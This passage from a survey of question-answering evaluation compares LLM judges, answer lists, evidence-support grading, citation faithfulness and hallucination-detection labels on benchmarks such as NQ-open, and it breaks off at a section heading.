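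The *InfoMem* rule requires less outside knowledge, because the judge only has to check whether the response contains information that isn't on the list. But it also marks many helpful answers incorrect. In one *AA-Omniscience* example of a correct response, the system gives the acronym "NAS" and then explains what it stands for. The rule of Han and colleagues would mark this response incorrect because of the explanation. Their own systems put the final answer in a box, so additions are probably less common there than in ordinary chat.

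A judge can detect a false addition without outside knowledge if it contradicts the rest of the response. *Lost in the Noise* (2026), a study of how irrelevant context affects reasoning models, adds a rule against such inconsistency. If the accepted answer is 8 and a response says "8 players" but then lists 7 or 9, the judge must mark it incorrect. SimpleQA Verified is less clear about this case, because a judge could treat the wrong list either as extra information or as contradicting the accepted answer.

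### How early judges compared with people

Wang and colleagues used their hand-graded responses to compare three automatic graders. The first was the string matching described earlier. The second was BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words in two texts. They counted a similarity of 0.5 or more as a match. The third was GPT-3.5 prompted to act as a judge, the same OpenAI model that Kamalloo and colleagues call InstructGPT. The table shows how often each grader agreed with the human grade on NQ-open, and the last row shows how often a second person did.

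| Grader | FiD | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT-3.5 | ChatGPT-4 | Bing Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 89.7% | 84.8% | 80.3% | 82.5% | 82.3% |
| BERTScore | 75.1% | 69.5% | 72.8% | 76.0% | 67.5% |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 93.6% | 84.1% | 82.2% | 80.9% | 69.5% |
| Another person | 96.3% | 96.8% | 95.6% | 96.6% | 95.5% |

The judge was clearly better than string matching on FiD's short answers, but slightly worse on average over the five systems. It did poorly on Bing Chat, where it agreed with people on only 69.5% of responses. People judged about 80% of those responses correct, so a grader that accepted everything would have agreed with them about 80% of the time. The published accuracy and F1 imply that the judge accepted only about 54% of the responses, so most of its errors were rejections of responses that people had judged correct. Bing Chat's answers were long and contained a lot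 of additional information, and Wang and colleagues found that the judge did much worse on such answers.

BERTScore did badly on every system. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues put the question in front of both texts before comparing them, which makes even a wrong answer look similar to the right one.

The judges that Kamalloo and colleagues tested were better at recovering right answers. Of the 493 right responses that exact match had rejected, BEM still rejected 217, InstructGPT 149 and GPT-4 137. The judges accepted most of the responses that exact match had rejected because of wording or level of detail. They helped less with list-style questions, and hardly at all where the question was ambiguous or the accepted answer was wrong.

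The same study shows what the judges wrongly accepted. People had rejected 86 of the responses that InstructGPT gave without sample answers in its prompt. The researchers could find no support for 47 of these, which they called unattributable. InstructGPT's long statements often included extra information, some of it invented.

| Judge | Right responses still rejected, of 493 | Unattributable responses accepted, of 47 | Rank correlation with people |
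|---|---|---|---|
| BEM | 217 | 18 | 0.70 |
| InstructGPT | 149 | 30 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4 | 137 | 9 | 0.79 |

InstructGPT recovered many more right answers than BEM did, but it also accepted nearly two thirds of the unattributable answers. GPT-4 was the best of the three on both measures. All three ranked the twelve systems much more like people did than exact match, whose ranking had a correlation of 0.23 with the human ranking.

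A judge's total score can look accurate because errors in opposite directions cancel. InstructGPT answered 301 questions without being shown sample answers. GPT-4 accepted 207 of the responses (68.8%), close to the 215 (71.4%) that people accepted. At least 9 of the 207 were wrong, so GPT-4 must have rejected at least 17 right ones. By the same arithmetic, InstructGPT as judge rejected at least 13 right responses, even though the total score it gave was almost 6 points too high.

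InstructGPT was grading its own answers here, but the style of the responses seems a better explanation for its grades than a bias towards its own output. It scored its own short answers, produced with sample answers in the prompt, at 67.8%, 8 points below the human figure. BEM also favoured the longer answers over the shorter ones.

### The Oscar for best actor in 1975

Kamalloo and colleagues use the response "Jack Nicholson" as an example of an unattributable answer that misleads automatic graders. The response is wrong only if "in 1975" refers to the ceremony, which is the more literal reading. Art Carney won that year for *Harry and Tonto*. If the phrase refers to the film year, the response is right and easy to support, because Nicholson won for *One Flew Over the Cuckoo's Nest*.

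We can't tell from a "yes" here whether the judge knew about the two ways of dating an Oscar or accepted a confident, detailed answer without checking it. If the list contained only "Art Carney", a judge that followed it strictly would have to reject Nicholson, whichever way the questioner dated the award.

If other responses among the 47 are also right on a second reading, the figures of 18, 30 and 9 overstate the judges' errors. A fairer test would record the reading under which each response is wrong, or leave out questions with two reasonable readings. The example still shows how detail can mislead, because naming the film makes the response sound better informed without telling us which year the questioner meant.

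### Agreement with people in 2026

Two studies from 2026 report much higher agreement than Wang and colleagues found with GPT-3.5. Han and colleagues used Kimi-K2.6 as the judge. It agreed with a human annotator on 99.5% of responses to CorpusQA, which asks questions about large collections of documents, and on 96.8% of responses to LongMemEval, which asks about long conversations.

Those agreement figures were easier to reach because most of the responses were wrong and the judge's rule is strict. On LongMemEval, the judge accepted only 10% of the checked system's responses, so a grader that rejected everything would have agreed with the judge 90% of the time. If the annotator checked all 500 responses, 96.8% agreement means 16 disagreements, which is a lot compared with the 50 responses that the judge accepted. The system's true score could therefore differ noticeably from the reported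 one.

Pan and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Sol as a judge to give each response full, partial or no credit. It agreed with human annotators on 92.2% of responses from four leading models, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.854. Three-level grading is harder than yes-or-no grading because the judge has to check each accepted answer separately.

The judge gave full credit slightly more often than the annotators did for all four models, by 1.4 percentage points on average. The gap was largest, at 2.0 points, for GPT-5.6-Sol's own responses. That difference is too small to show that the model favours itself, but it could matter when two models are only a point apart. The judge and the annotators ranked the four models in the same order.

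Neither study used NQ-open, and both asked people to apply the same rule as the judge. High agreement therefore shows that the judge applies its instructions much as a person would, but not that the instructions are good or that the accepted answers are true.

### When the judge disagrees with the list

A language model used as a judge needs some knowledge that is not on the list, such as the fact that "Tim Cook" and "Timothy Donald Cook" are the same person. But its knowledge may also contradict an accepted answer, and the judge can then either follow the list or override it.

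Most prompts tell the judge to favour the list. Wang and colleagues ask whether the response is correct "according to the question and golden answers". Pan and colleagues forbid external knowledge, but they also tell the judge to accept aliases and converted units, which are hard to recognize without such knowledge. Kamalloo and colleagues show the judge the accepted answer but ask only whether the response is correct, without specifying whether to grade by the list.

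That difference in wording may help explain why the two studies disagree on whether a model accepts more answers than people do. Both used the same OpenAI model to grade its own answers to NQ-open questions. In Kamalloo and colleagues' study, the model accepted 77.1% of answers and people accepted 71.4%. In Wang and colleagues' study, the published accuracy and F1 imply that the model accepted about 59% and people about 65%. The studies also differed in their choice of questions and in how people graded, so the prompt is probably not the whole explanation.

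The human graders also had different instructions. Kamalloo and colleagues had theirs judge without the list, while Wang and colleagues had theirs follow it even where it was factually wrong. Agreement with the human graders therefore means agreement about the truth in the first study and agreement about the list in the second. For example, a judge that rejects "film", an answer on the list, because it knows the *Star Wars* novel came out before the film would count as mistaken in the second study, but its independence would count in its favour in the first.

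If the judge follows the list, the grade shows whether the response means the same as an accepted answer. Like exact match, such a judge accepts "K'iche" and rejects "mestizos". Its errors are at least predictable, and correcting the list fixes them.

If the judge overrides the list, a passing grade means that the judge classified the response as true. The judge may then rightly accept "Jicheng", but changing the judge can change the score even if the responses and the list don't change. The judge may also make the same mistakes as the system. For example, a judge that wrongly treats Fort Hood as the largest US military base would accept that answer from the system.

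Whether overriding the list makes grades more accurate depends on how often the judge can answer the questions correctly from memory. GPT-4.1, the judge Haas and colleagues use, does so on only 39.8% of the SimpleQA Verified questions. Suppose the list is wrong on 3% of questions, the judge's memory is wrong on 60%, and these errors are independent. When exactly one of them is right, it is the list about 98% of the time, so such a judge should almost never override the list.

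NQ-open's questions are easier, and experts found about one in six of the original short annotations wrong. A leading model of 2026 may well have more accurate answers than the list for many of these questions. But if a judge relies on the list for obscure questions and on its memory for familiar ones, its grades don't all measure the same thing, and a plain "correct" or "incorrect" doesn't show which source it used.

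The simplest remedy is to have the judge report separately whether the response matches the list and whether the list seems wrong or incomplete. The first output can serve as the grade, and a person can check the items flagged by the second. For the Beijing question, the judge would mark "Jicheng" as not matching "Peking" but flag it as an answer that may be missing from the list.

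## Checking whether evidence supports the response

A response can match the list of accepted answers, or satisfy a judge that follows the list, even if no document supports it. Checking for support requires a separate grade, which uses the question, the response and some evidence, but not the accepted answers. NQ-open doesn't include evidence pages, but a retrieval system can supply passages.

### From a response to a support grade

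Rashkin and colleagues call their standard "Attributable to Identified Sources", or AIS. A response has to meet four conditions:

- The system provides specific parts of some body of text or data along with the response.
- A reader can tell what the response means, given the conversation so far and the date.
- The response, restated in full, is a declarative sentence that makes sense on its own.
- An ordinary reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that this sentence holds "according to" those parts.

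A grader can apply the standard in four steps: decide which evidence to use, restate the response as claims that can each be understood on their own, test each claim against that evidence, and combine the results.

The evidence might be the page that NQ's annotator used, all the passages a system retrieved, or only the passage it cited. Suppose a system retrieves five passages, takes its answer, "Jicheng", from the third but cites the first. The retrieved passages support the answer, but the cited passage does not. The date of the evidence matters too, because web pages change. Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Attributed Question Answering*, therefore judged every response against a single copy of Wikipedia from 13 October 2021.

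A closed-book model supplies no evidence, so its support score may mean something different from that of a system that can search files. Gupta, Kharatmol and colleagues (2026), in *ORBITAI*, ran a small test with 100 questions about an invented workplace. They scored support for the closed-book model on only the 20 questions that the workplace files could not answer, and they warn against comparing that score with those of systems that could search the files.

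The second step, restating the response, fills in what the response leaves out. In one of Rashkin and colleagues' examples, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". The full claim is that George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. It has to include the album's release as well as his name, because Harrison was 25 for only a year. For a short answer, the question supplies the missing words, so "Peking" becomes "Beijing was previously known as Peking".

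Rashkin and colleagues have raters decide whether a response is clear before they see the source. Raters who can already see the source tend to use it to fill gaps in an unclear response, and so grade too leniently.

In the third step, raters apply the "according to" test strictly. A claim fails if it changes even a slight detail of the source or leaves out important context. But raters still have to make some inferences. A passage that gives Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date supports the claim about his age, but the reader has to do the subtraction. A passage that gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes supports the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes, but only if the reader knows that those films make up the trilogy. Because such cases are hard to judge, five people rate each response.

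The evidence for one response can also come from several documents. In the workplace Gupta and colleagues describe, someone might ask who owns a software feature and when it is due. The owner is listed in the specification and the due date is in the task tracker. A grader who checked the whole answer against each document separately would find that neither supports it, so the grader should either split the answer into two claims or read the documents together.

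The last step is to combine the results. Rashkin and colleagues fail the whole response if any part of it lacks support. Suppose the evidence is a history of Beijing's names that never mentions newspapers, and the response is "Peking, the spelling that The New York Times used until 1986". The evidence supports one of the response's two claims. The response fails under their rule, scores 1/2 if the grader reports the share of supported claims, and is "partially" supported on a three-level scale. It seems best to report separately whether the evidence supports the claim that answers the question, since most readers would care more about an unsupported "Peking" than an unsupported remark about spelling.

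### Four combinations of matching and support

The support grade and the list grade can combine in four ways.

| On the list? | Supported? | Question, in brief | Response and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Whom did the US fight in World War I? | "Germany", with a passage on the US declaration of war against Germany in 1917 |
| Yes | No | How many districts does Alabama have? | "seven", with the passage about seven states that tax food |
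| No | Yes | Where did the tea in the Boston Tea Party come from? | "China", with a passage about the East India Company's right to sell tea from China in the colonies |
| No | No | When did graphite replace lead in pencils? | "1835", with a passage explaining that pencils never contained lead |

The tea question shows where a support grade helps most. Its accepted answers are "England" and two forms of the East India Company's name, so exact match rejects "China". Bohnet and colleagues found similar problems with names and dates. For the voice of Marge Simpson, the list had only "Julie Deborah Kavner", so exact match rejected "Julie Kavner". For the last time Clemson University won the national football championship, the list had 2016, so exact match rejected the system's answer of 2018. Wikipedia passages supported both "Julie Kavner" and 2018.

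Neither grade shows that a response is true. NQ's annotators took their answers from Wikipedia, so a mistake on a page can appear in both the list and the evidence, and a false answer then passes both tests. A true answer can also fail both, as "Jicheng" probably would if the evidence were the article about Beijing's renaming in 1949.

A response can be supported by the evidence without answering the question. *CLAPNQ* (Rosenthal, Sil and colleagues, 2025) includes a model answer to "what is the story of call of duty zombie". It describes the world of *Call of Duty: Black Ops III* in 2065 and adds that the game has a separate Zombies mode. The passage supports all of this, but the answer says almost nothing about the story of the Zombies mode. Restating the response together with the question would expose the problem, because the passage does not support the claim that this is the story of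 the Zombies mode.

### A wrong answer that Wikipedia supported

One EfficientQA question was about the largest US military base by population. The accepted answer was Fort Bragg, but a system answered "fort hood". Min and colleagues point out that Wikipedia's article on Fort Hood called it "the most populous U.S. military installation in the world". The answer therefore passes the support test even though it is wrong, so grading against the list works better here.

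A second source might help, but a stricter reading of the article wouldn't, because the sentence is clear. If another article names Fort Bragg, both answers have support, and the grader has to report the conflict or decide which source to trust. Rashkin and colleagues suggest assessing the quality of sources separately, and Bohnet and colleagues point out that readers who have the source can judge it for themselves.

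Such cases seem to be rare. Min and colleagues examined 50 questions with "possibly correct" responses and attributed only two to conflicting information in Wikipedia.

### The right words in the wrong passage

Searching a passage for the accepted answer is a poor way to check whether the passage supports the response, as the Alabama tax passage shows. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives another example, in which a system answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a document that begins "Berlin has the best night-life". Numbers and years probably cause this error most often, because they appear in passages on any subject.

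The two checks gave very different results for one of Bohnet and colleagues' systems. PaLM, a large language model from Google, first answered each question from memory. A search program then retrieved 50 passages and cited one that contained PaLM's answer. Human raters found that the cited passage supported the answer in only 55.6% of cases. The other cases presumably include some in which none of the 50 passages contained PaLM's answer, and many in which the answer was wrong and appeared in a passage about something else.

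### Exact match compared with human ratings of support

Bohnet and colleagues tested many systems on NQ-open, requiring each to return an answer and a Wikipedia paragraph to support it. For 1,000 randomly chosen questions, five trained raters judged each pair of answer and paragraph, and the majority decided. The table shows five of the systems.

| How the system answers and cites | Exact match | Supported, according to raters |
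|---|---|---|
| Reads the top retrieved passage and cites it | 41.1% | 65.5% |
| Reads 50 passages and cites the top one | 53.3% | 51.0% |
| Reads 50 passages and cites the highest-ranked one that contains its answer | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Answers from memory, then searches for a passage | 49.5% | 55.6% |
| Generates an answer and a Wikipedia address, from which a program picks a paragraph | 50.1% | 46.0% |

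A design change that raises exact match can lower support. Reading 50 passages instead of one raised exact match by 12 points, but support fell by more than 14 points if the system still cited the top passage. The extra passages presumably helped the system find listed answers that were not in the passage it cited.

The first system scored 24 points higher on support than on exact match, so at least about a quarter of its answers must have had support without being on the list. Some of these would be right answers like "Julie Kavner". Others may be wrong, because a system that copies its answer from a single passage and cites that passage will often have support even if the passage is mistaken or about a different reading of the question.

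Across the systems, the correlation between exact match and the raters' support scores was only 0.45. Bohnet and colleagues take this as a sign that answer lists and string matching are limited, and their examples show that the lists cause some of the disagreement. But even a complete and accurate list would not make the correlation perfect, because the support score also depends on the choice of passage. The second and third systems in the table have the same exact-match score, but their support scores differ by 12 points.

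Because human ratings are expensive, Bohnet and colleagues also tested an automatic grader called AutoAIS, a language model with 11 billion parameters trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Its scores for whole systems had a correlation of 0.96 with the human scores, so it can help a developer compare two systems. Agreement on individual responses was much lower and varied from system to system, so the researchers advise against relying on single AutoAIS grades.

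The correlation for whole systems also weakened when a system used AutoAIS to choose its citations. Human raters scored these systems lower than the automatic scores would predict, probably because choosing the passage that AutoAIS scores highest also favors passages that it overrates.

### Credit only when the system finds the right page

*KILT* (2020), a benchmark that combines several tasks requiring knowledge, checks evidence without human raters. For each question it has one or more sets of Wikipedia pages that support an accepted answer. If a set contains *R* pages, and *r* of them are among the system's top *R* retrieved pages, then

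R-precision = r / R

The program uses the set with the highest R-precision, and a response earns its usual points only if that value is 1. Most of KILT's datasets need just one page per question, so the right page has to come first in the system's ranking. Suppose a system gives an accepted answer to 50 of 100 questions and ranks the right page first for 60, but does both for only 38. Its exact-match score is 50% and its KILT score is 38%.

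This rule withholds credit from many lucky guesses and answers from memory, but it doesn't check whether the page supports the answer. If one Wikipedia page about Alabama contained both the sentence about districts and the sentence about food tax, a system that took "seven" from the tax sentence would get full credit.

The rule also penalizes a system that finds good evidence on an unlisted page. For KILT, annotators looked for more passages that support NQ's answers, which raised the average from 1 to 1.57 passages per answer, according to Bohnet and colleagues. The lists are probably still far from complete, since a well-known fact may appear on dozens of pages.

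Some KILT tasks have weak evidence. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that ELI5, a set of questions from Reddit, has no annotated passages. KILT pairs the ELI5 questions with retrieved Wikipedia documents that may not contain the answer.

### Unsupported claims in longer responses

A support grade can also check the extra information that language models put in their answers. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Where are One Direction from?", with "London, England" as the accepted answer. GPT-3.5 gave that answer but also mentioned Mullingar, the Irish town where one member of the band grew up. The addition is correct, but the passage did not support it.

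The researchers gave four models questions from NQ and two other datasets, each with the passage that people had marked as containing the answer. At least two people rated how far the passage supported each response. They judged 85.3% of the 544 responses fully supported, 9% partly supported and 5.7% unsupported, so about one in seven contained something the passage didn't support, even though the model had been given the right passage.

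They then looked for an automatic measure that agreed with these judgements. One candidate was K-Precision, the share of the words in the response that also appear in the passage. It needs no judge, but it can give a high score to an unsupported response or a low score to a supported one, as these invented passages show.

| Response | Passage | K-Precision | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "seven" | "Alabama is one of seven states that tax food at the full rate." | 1/1 = 1 | No, if the question is about districts |
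| "Beijing was previously known as Peking" | "Peking is an older name for Beijing." | 2/6 = 0.33 | Yes |

K-Precision correlated with human judgements of individual responses at 0.50. GPT-4 as a judge of support did slightly better (0.55) and GPT-3.5 much worse (0.24). Model judges have since become very good at comparing responses with a list of accepted answers, but checking support is a different task, because the judge has to read a passage and must not fill gaps in the passage from memory.

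Adlakha and colleagues also ran the models on NQ with eight retrieved passages. They measured correctness by recall of the accepted answer's words.

| Model | Recall | K-Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 54.0% | 96.6% |
| Alpaca | 48.8% | 80.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.0% | 81.5% |
| Llama-2 | 59.3% | 83.3% |

The researchers see a trade-off, since GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 are more often correct than Flan-T5 but less faithful to the passages. Part of the difference may come from the length of the responses. Additional words can raise recall but not lower it, and ordinary words such as "previously" lower K-Precision if they don't appear in the passages. Flan-T5 had an exact-match score of 41.2% and Llama-2 0.6%, which suggests that Flan-T5 usually gave short answers.

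Rosenthal and colleagues' dataset is better suited to long responses. They chose questions from the original NQ for which annotators had marked a passage but no short answer, a type that NQ-open leaves out. Annotators then selected the relevant sentences in each passage and used them to write answers averaging 57 words. Nearly half of the 4,946 questions are unanswerable, and each of these is paired with a random passage from the Wikipedia page. In their 2025 tests, language models still had trouble keeping to the passage and recognizing when it did not contain the answer.

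### When the passage contradicts what the model learned

A supported answer could come from the passage or from the model's memory. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) separates the two by changing the passages. One NQ question is "Who did US fight in world war 1?", and its passage mentions that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. The researchers replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" throughout the passage and made "Taiwan" the accepted answer. A model should now answer "Taiwan" if it uses the passage and "Germany" if it relies on memory.

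The researchers made such changes automatically for answers that were people, dates, numbers, organizations or places. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. Their main measure is the memorization ratio. If *p*ₒ is the share of questions on which the model keeps the original answer, and *p*ₛ the share on which it gives the substitute, then

memorization ratio = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ)

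The main model was a version of T5, trained on NQ with one retrieved passage per question. It rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time. On some sets of questions it kept the original answer up to 20% of the time, and a similar model trained on news questions did so up to 75% of the time. Among models with 60 million to 11 billion parameters, the larger ones kept the original answer more often.

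The ratio leaves out a third outcome, the model giving some other answer. Suppose a model gives the original answer on 20% of questions, the substitute on 50% and something else on 30%. Its memorization ratio is 0.29, but half of its answers lack support from the passage. Some unsupported answers may be due to the altered passages. People picked out the intended answer 82% of the time when they read the altered passages, compared with 91% for the originals.

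Longpre and colleagues call it a hallucination when a model ignores the passage and repeats what it memorized. This fits a definition based on whether the passage supports the answer. But the memorized answer, "Germany", is true, while the altered passage's answer, "Taiwan", is absurd, and many users would prefer a system that rejected the altered passage. Following the passage is clearly better when it is newer than the model's training data, as when a model has memorized Clemson's 2016 title and the passage gives the 2018 one. Training on altered passages reduced the reliance on memory to a negligible level and raised F1 by 4 to 7 points on questions from a different dataset.

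Training seems to strongly affect how much a model relies on its memory. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), the retrieval system FiD learned from several passages per question instead of one, and its memorization ratio was below 3.6% on NQ and 8.5% on TriviaQA. The ratio rose when the retrieved passages contained the answer less often. A model that often trains on a passage without the answer may learn to rely on its memory, which would explain the earlier result.

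Another test is whether a model declines to answer when given an irrelevant passage. Adlakha and colleagues told their models to reply "I don't know" if the passage did not contain the answer. On NQ, GPT-3.5 declined 98% of the time when the passage was irrelevant, and Alpaca never did. But GPT-3.5 also declined 47% of the time when it had the right passage, so its refusals don't show that it read the passages carefully. In Gupta and colleagues' 2026 test, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite correctly declined all 20 unanswerable questions, whether or not it could search the files. Llama 3.2, a much smaller model, declined 70% to 75% of them with retrieval and 10% without. Twenty questions are too few for a precise comparison.

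### Whether the cited passage shaped the answer

Wallat and colleagues distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. To be faithful, it must also name a document that the system retrieved and that influenced the statement. For example, a model might answer from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cite a document that agrees. That citation is correct but not faithful, and Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization.

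Some systems can't give faithful citations. In Bohnet and colleagues' experiments, PaLM answered before the search program looked for a passage, so no passage it found could have shaped the answer.

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization in Command R+, a 2024 model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents and cite them. The model answered NQ questions with five retrieved passages. The researchers took a short phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", for which the model had cited a source, and added that phrase alone to the end of a different document. They ran the question again to see whether the model would cite the altered document for the same phrase.

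| Document that received the phrase | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but had not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

These figures cover only the cases in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer, about two thirds of them. A phrase on its own does not support a claim, so the model seems to choose many of its citations by matching words.

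The paper's abstract describes this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. The 57% is the rate at which the model cited documents that the researchers had altered, and ordinary citations may be faithful more often. The result also doesn't show that the answers came from memory. The document the model originally cited was presumably still in the prompt, so the model could have taken the answer from it and cited the altered document as well.

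A more direct test would change the relevant fact in the cited document, as Longpre and colleagues did with "Germany". If the answer stays the same and the model still cites the document, the citation is not faithful. A grader who only checks whether a response has support can skip this test, because support does not depend on how the model reached its answer. The test matters more to someone who plans to update a system's documents and expects its answers to change with them.

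## Turning grades into hallucination labels

A hallucination detector estimates whether a model's response is wrong without seeing the right answer. To test one, researchers need to know which responses are wrong, so they usually compare each response with a benchmark's accepted answers. Errors in that comparison can raise or lower the detector's score.

### How a detector study uses the list

According to the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, most tests pair the detector's score for a response with a label obtained by checking that response against the list of accepted answers. In a typical test, Bhatnagar and colleagues had three small models answer questions from NQ-open and other benchmarks, and GPT-4o labeled each response "right" or "wrong" by comparing it with the accepted answer. They then checked whether their detector gave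 lower confidence to the responses labeled wrong.

Detectors get their scores in several ways:

- **Perplexity** measures how improbable the model found the words of its own response, averaged over the response.
- **Semantic entropy** has the model answer the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread.
- **A probe** is a small classifier that reads the model's internal states. Bhatnagar and colleagues' detector is a probe, and it can run before the model has written a word of its answer.

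Perplexity and semantic entropy don't use the accepted answers, so a bad list changes their test results but not the scores they give to answers. A probe learns from labels that depend on the list, so a bad list affects both its training and its test results.

The usual measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right response gets a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A detector that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

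Suppose two right responses have uncertainty scores of 0.1 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have scores of 0.4 and 0.9. The wrong response has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a right and a wrong response, so AUROC is 0.75. If the grader mistakenly rejects the right response that scored 0.6, the only response still labeled right has the lowest score, and AUROC rises to 1 even though the detector is no better.

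### The label rules in use

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, 2025) and Valjakka and colleagues collected the rules that well-known detector studies use to label short answers.

| Basis of the label | When a response counts as right |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | Score above 0.3 or 0.5, or a range of thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Token F1 | Score above 0.3 |
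| Similarity of the two texts' numerical representations | Similarity above 0.5 or 0.9 |
| AlignScore, a small model trained to check factual consistency | Score above 0.5 |
| Entailment | The accepted answer implies the response |
| Language model as judge | The judge finds that the response agrees with the accepted answer |

The threshold alone can decide a label. "It was called Peking" scores 0.4 on ROUGE-L, so it counts as correct in a study that uses a threshold of 0.3 but as a hallucination in one that uses 0.5.

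### Two formulas applied to four responses

Valjakka and colleagues write the two possible meanings of a label as formulas. Let *a* be the response, *R* the accepted answers and *c* any one of the response's factual claims. "R ⊨ c" means that the accepted answers are enough to establish the claim, "R ⊭ c" that they are not, and "R ⊨ ¬c" that they contradict it. The label is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise:

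Reference-faithfulness label = 1 if, for some claim c in a, R ⊭ c

Factual-correctness label = 1 if, for some claim c in a, R ⊨ ¬c or (c is verifiable and c is false)

The word "verifiable" limits the second formula to specific details such as names, dates and numbers, so a vague remark does not make a response a hallucination.

One of the study's questions is which city the River Yarra flows through, and the accepted answer is "Melbourne". The table shows both formulas applied to four responses. The last column gives the label from a judge that grades only the part of each response that answers the question, as a judge using the SimpleQA Verified prompt generally does.

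| Response | Reference-faithfulness | Factual-correctness | Core answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Melbourne" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Melbourne, the capital of Victoria" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Melbourne, the capital of Queensland" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Sydney" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two formulas differ only on the second response, which gives a correct answer and adds something true. Such responses are common because chat models seldom answer in just one word.

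Valjakka and colleagues classify all the rules they collected for short answers as reference-faithfulness rules, because none of them uses evidence beyond the accepted answer. That classification seems too broad. A judge that checks only whether the response gives the accepted answer may ignore additions, and would then pass "Melbourne, the capital of Queensland", which is a hallucination under both formulas. ROUGE-L identifies no claims and lowers the score for every extra word, whether the word adds a fact or only makes the sentence grammatical.

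### Right answers that are missing from the list

Neither formula reliably gives the correct label for "Jicheng", a former name of Beijing that NQ-open's list leaves out. The reference-faithfulness label is 1 because "Peking" does not establish that Beijing was once called Jicheng. The factual-correctness label is 0 only if we allow for names that are not on the list. If we read the list as complete, "Jicheng" contradicts it, and the label is 1 even though the claim is true, because the formula needs only one of its two conditions.

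Judges are likely to treat the list as complete. Under the factual-correctness prompt that Valjakka and colleagues used, judges must label a response a hallucination if its core answer conflicts with the accepted one by naming a "different entity/value/fact". A judge that takes this literally would reject "Jicheng".

One could drop the contradiction condition and label a response a hallucination only if it contains a false claim. The list would then be evidence about what is true, and other evidence could outweigh it. But someone would have to check every response that differs from the list, and researchers use lists largely to avoid that work.

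### What happens when the judge's instructions change

Valjakka and colleagues tested how much the choice of criterion matters, using 300 questions, about 100 each from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. HotpotQA's questions require facts from more than one page, and TruthfulQA's invite common misconceptions. None of the 300 questions came from NQ. Three small models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered every question, giving 900 responses.

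One annotator labeled all 900 responses by the factual-correctness criterion, and a second independently labeled 300 of them. They agreed on 90.3% of those 300, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. Both first compared each response with the accepted answers, and consulted Wikipedia or the web only if that wasn't enough to decide. The first annotator found hallucinations in 45% of Llama's responses, 38% of Gemma's and 51% of Mistral's.

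Seven language models then judged the same responses with different prompts. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the accepted answer contradicted or did not support, and forbade the use of outside knowledge. Under the factual-correctness prompt, a detail missing from the accepted answer did not count as a contradiction, and true additions were fine. The table shows each judge's kappa with the main annotator on the responses of two of the models.

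| Judge | Llama's responses, faithfulness prompt | Llama's responses, factual prompt | Mistral's responses, faithfulness prompt | Mistral's responses, factual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 | 0.779 | 0.021 | 0.619 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.530 | 0.756 | 0.194 | 0.626 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.536 | 0.655 | 0.389 | 0.601 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.712 | 0.764 | 0.693 | 0.706 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.567 | 0.591 | 0.378 | 0.496 |
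| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.313 | 0.483 | 0.213 | 0.428 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.370 | 0.303 | 0.278 | 0.218 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 labeled 144 of Mistral's 147 acceptable responses as hallucinations. On Llama's responses, GPT-5.4 raised 20 false alarms with the new prompt instead of 110, but it missed 13 real hallucinations instead of 1.

These "false alarms" count as errors only because the human labels followed the factual-correctness criterion. GPT-5.4 may have applied the faithfulness prompt exactly as written, since almost any sentence about Melbourne goes beyond the word "Melbourne". Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the annotator much more closely under the same prompt, perhaps because it read the instruction less literally. No human labeled the responses by the faithfulness criterion, so we can't tell which judge followed that prompt better.

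The smallest models had a different problem. They could apply the factual-correctness rules and still miss a false date or name. All seven judges passed a simple test of these rules with six made-up cases, but with the factual-correctness prompt, Llama-3-8B missed 117 of Mistral's 153 hallucinations.

The factual-correctness prompt was also longer and had a decision tree, which might have helped by itself. Valjakka and colleagues therefore wrote a structured version of the faithfulness prompt and a short version of the factual one, and had GPT-5-mini judge all 900 responses with each. These are the kappas with the main annotator:

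| | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reference-faithfulness | 0.409 | 0.305 |
| Factual-correctness | 0.714 | 0.739 |

The criterion accounts for nearly all the improvement. A decision tree added little to the factual prompt and lowered the faithfulness prompt's agreement with the annotator.

### Entailment, ROUGE-L and the effect of additions

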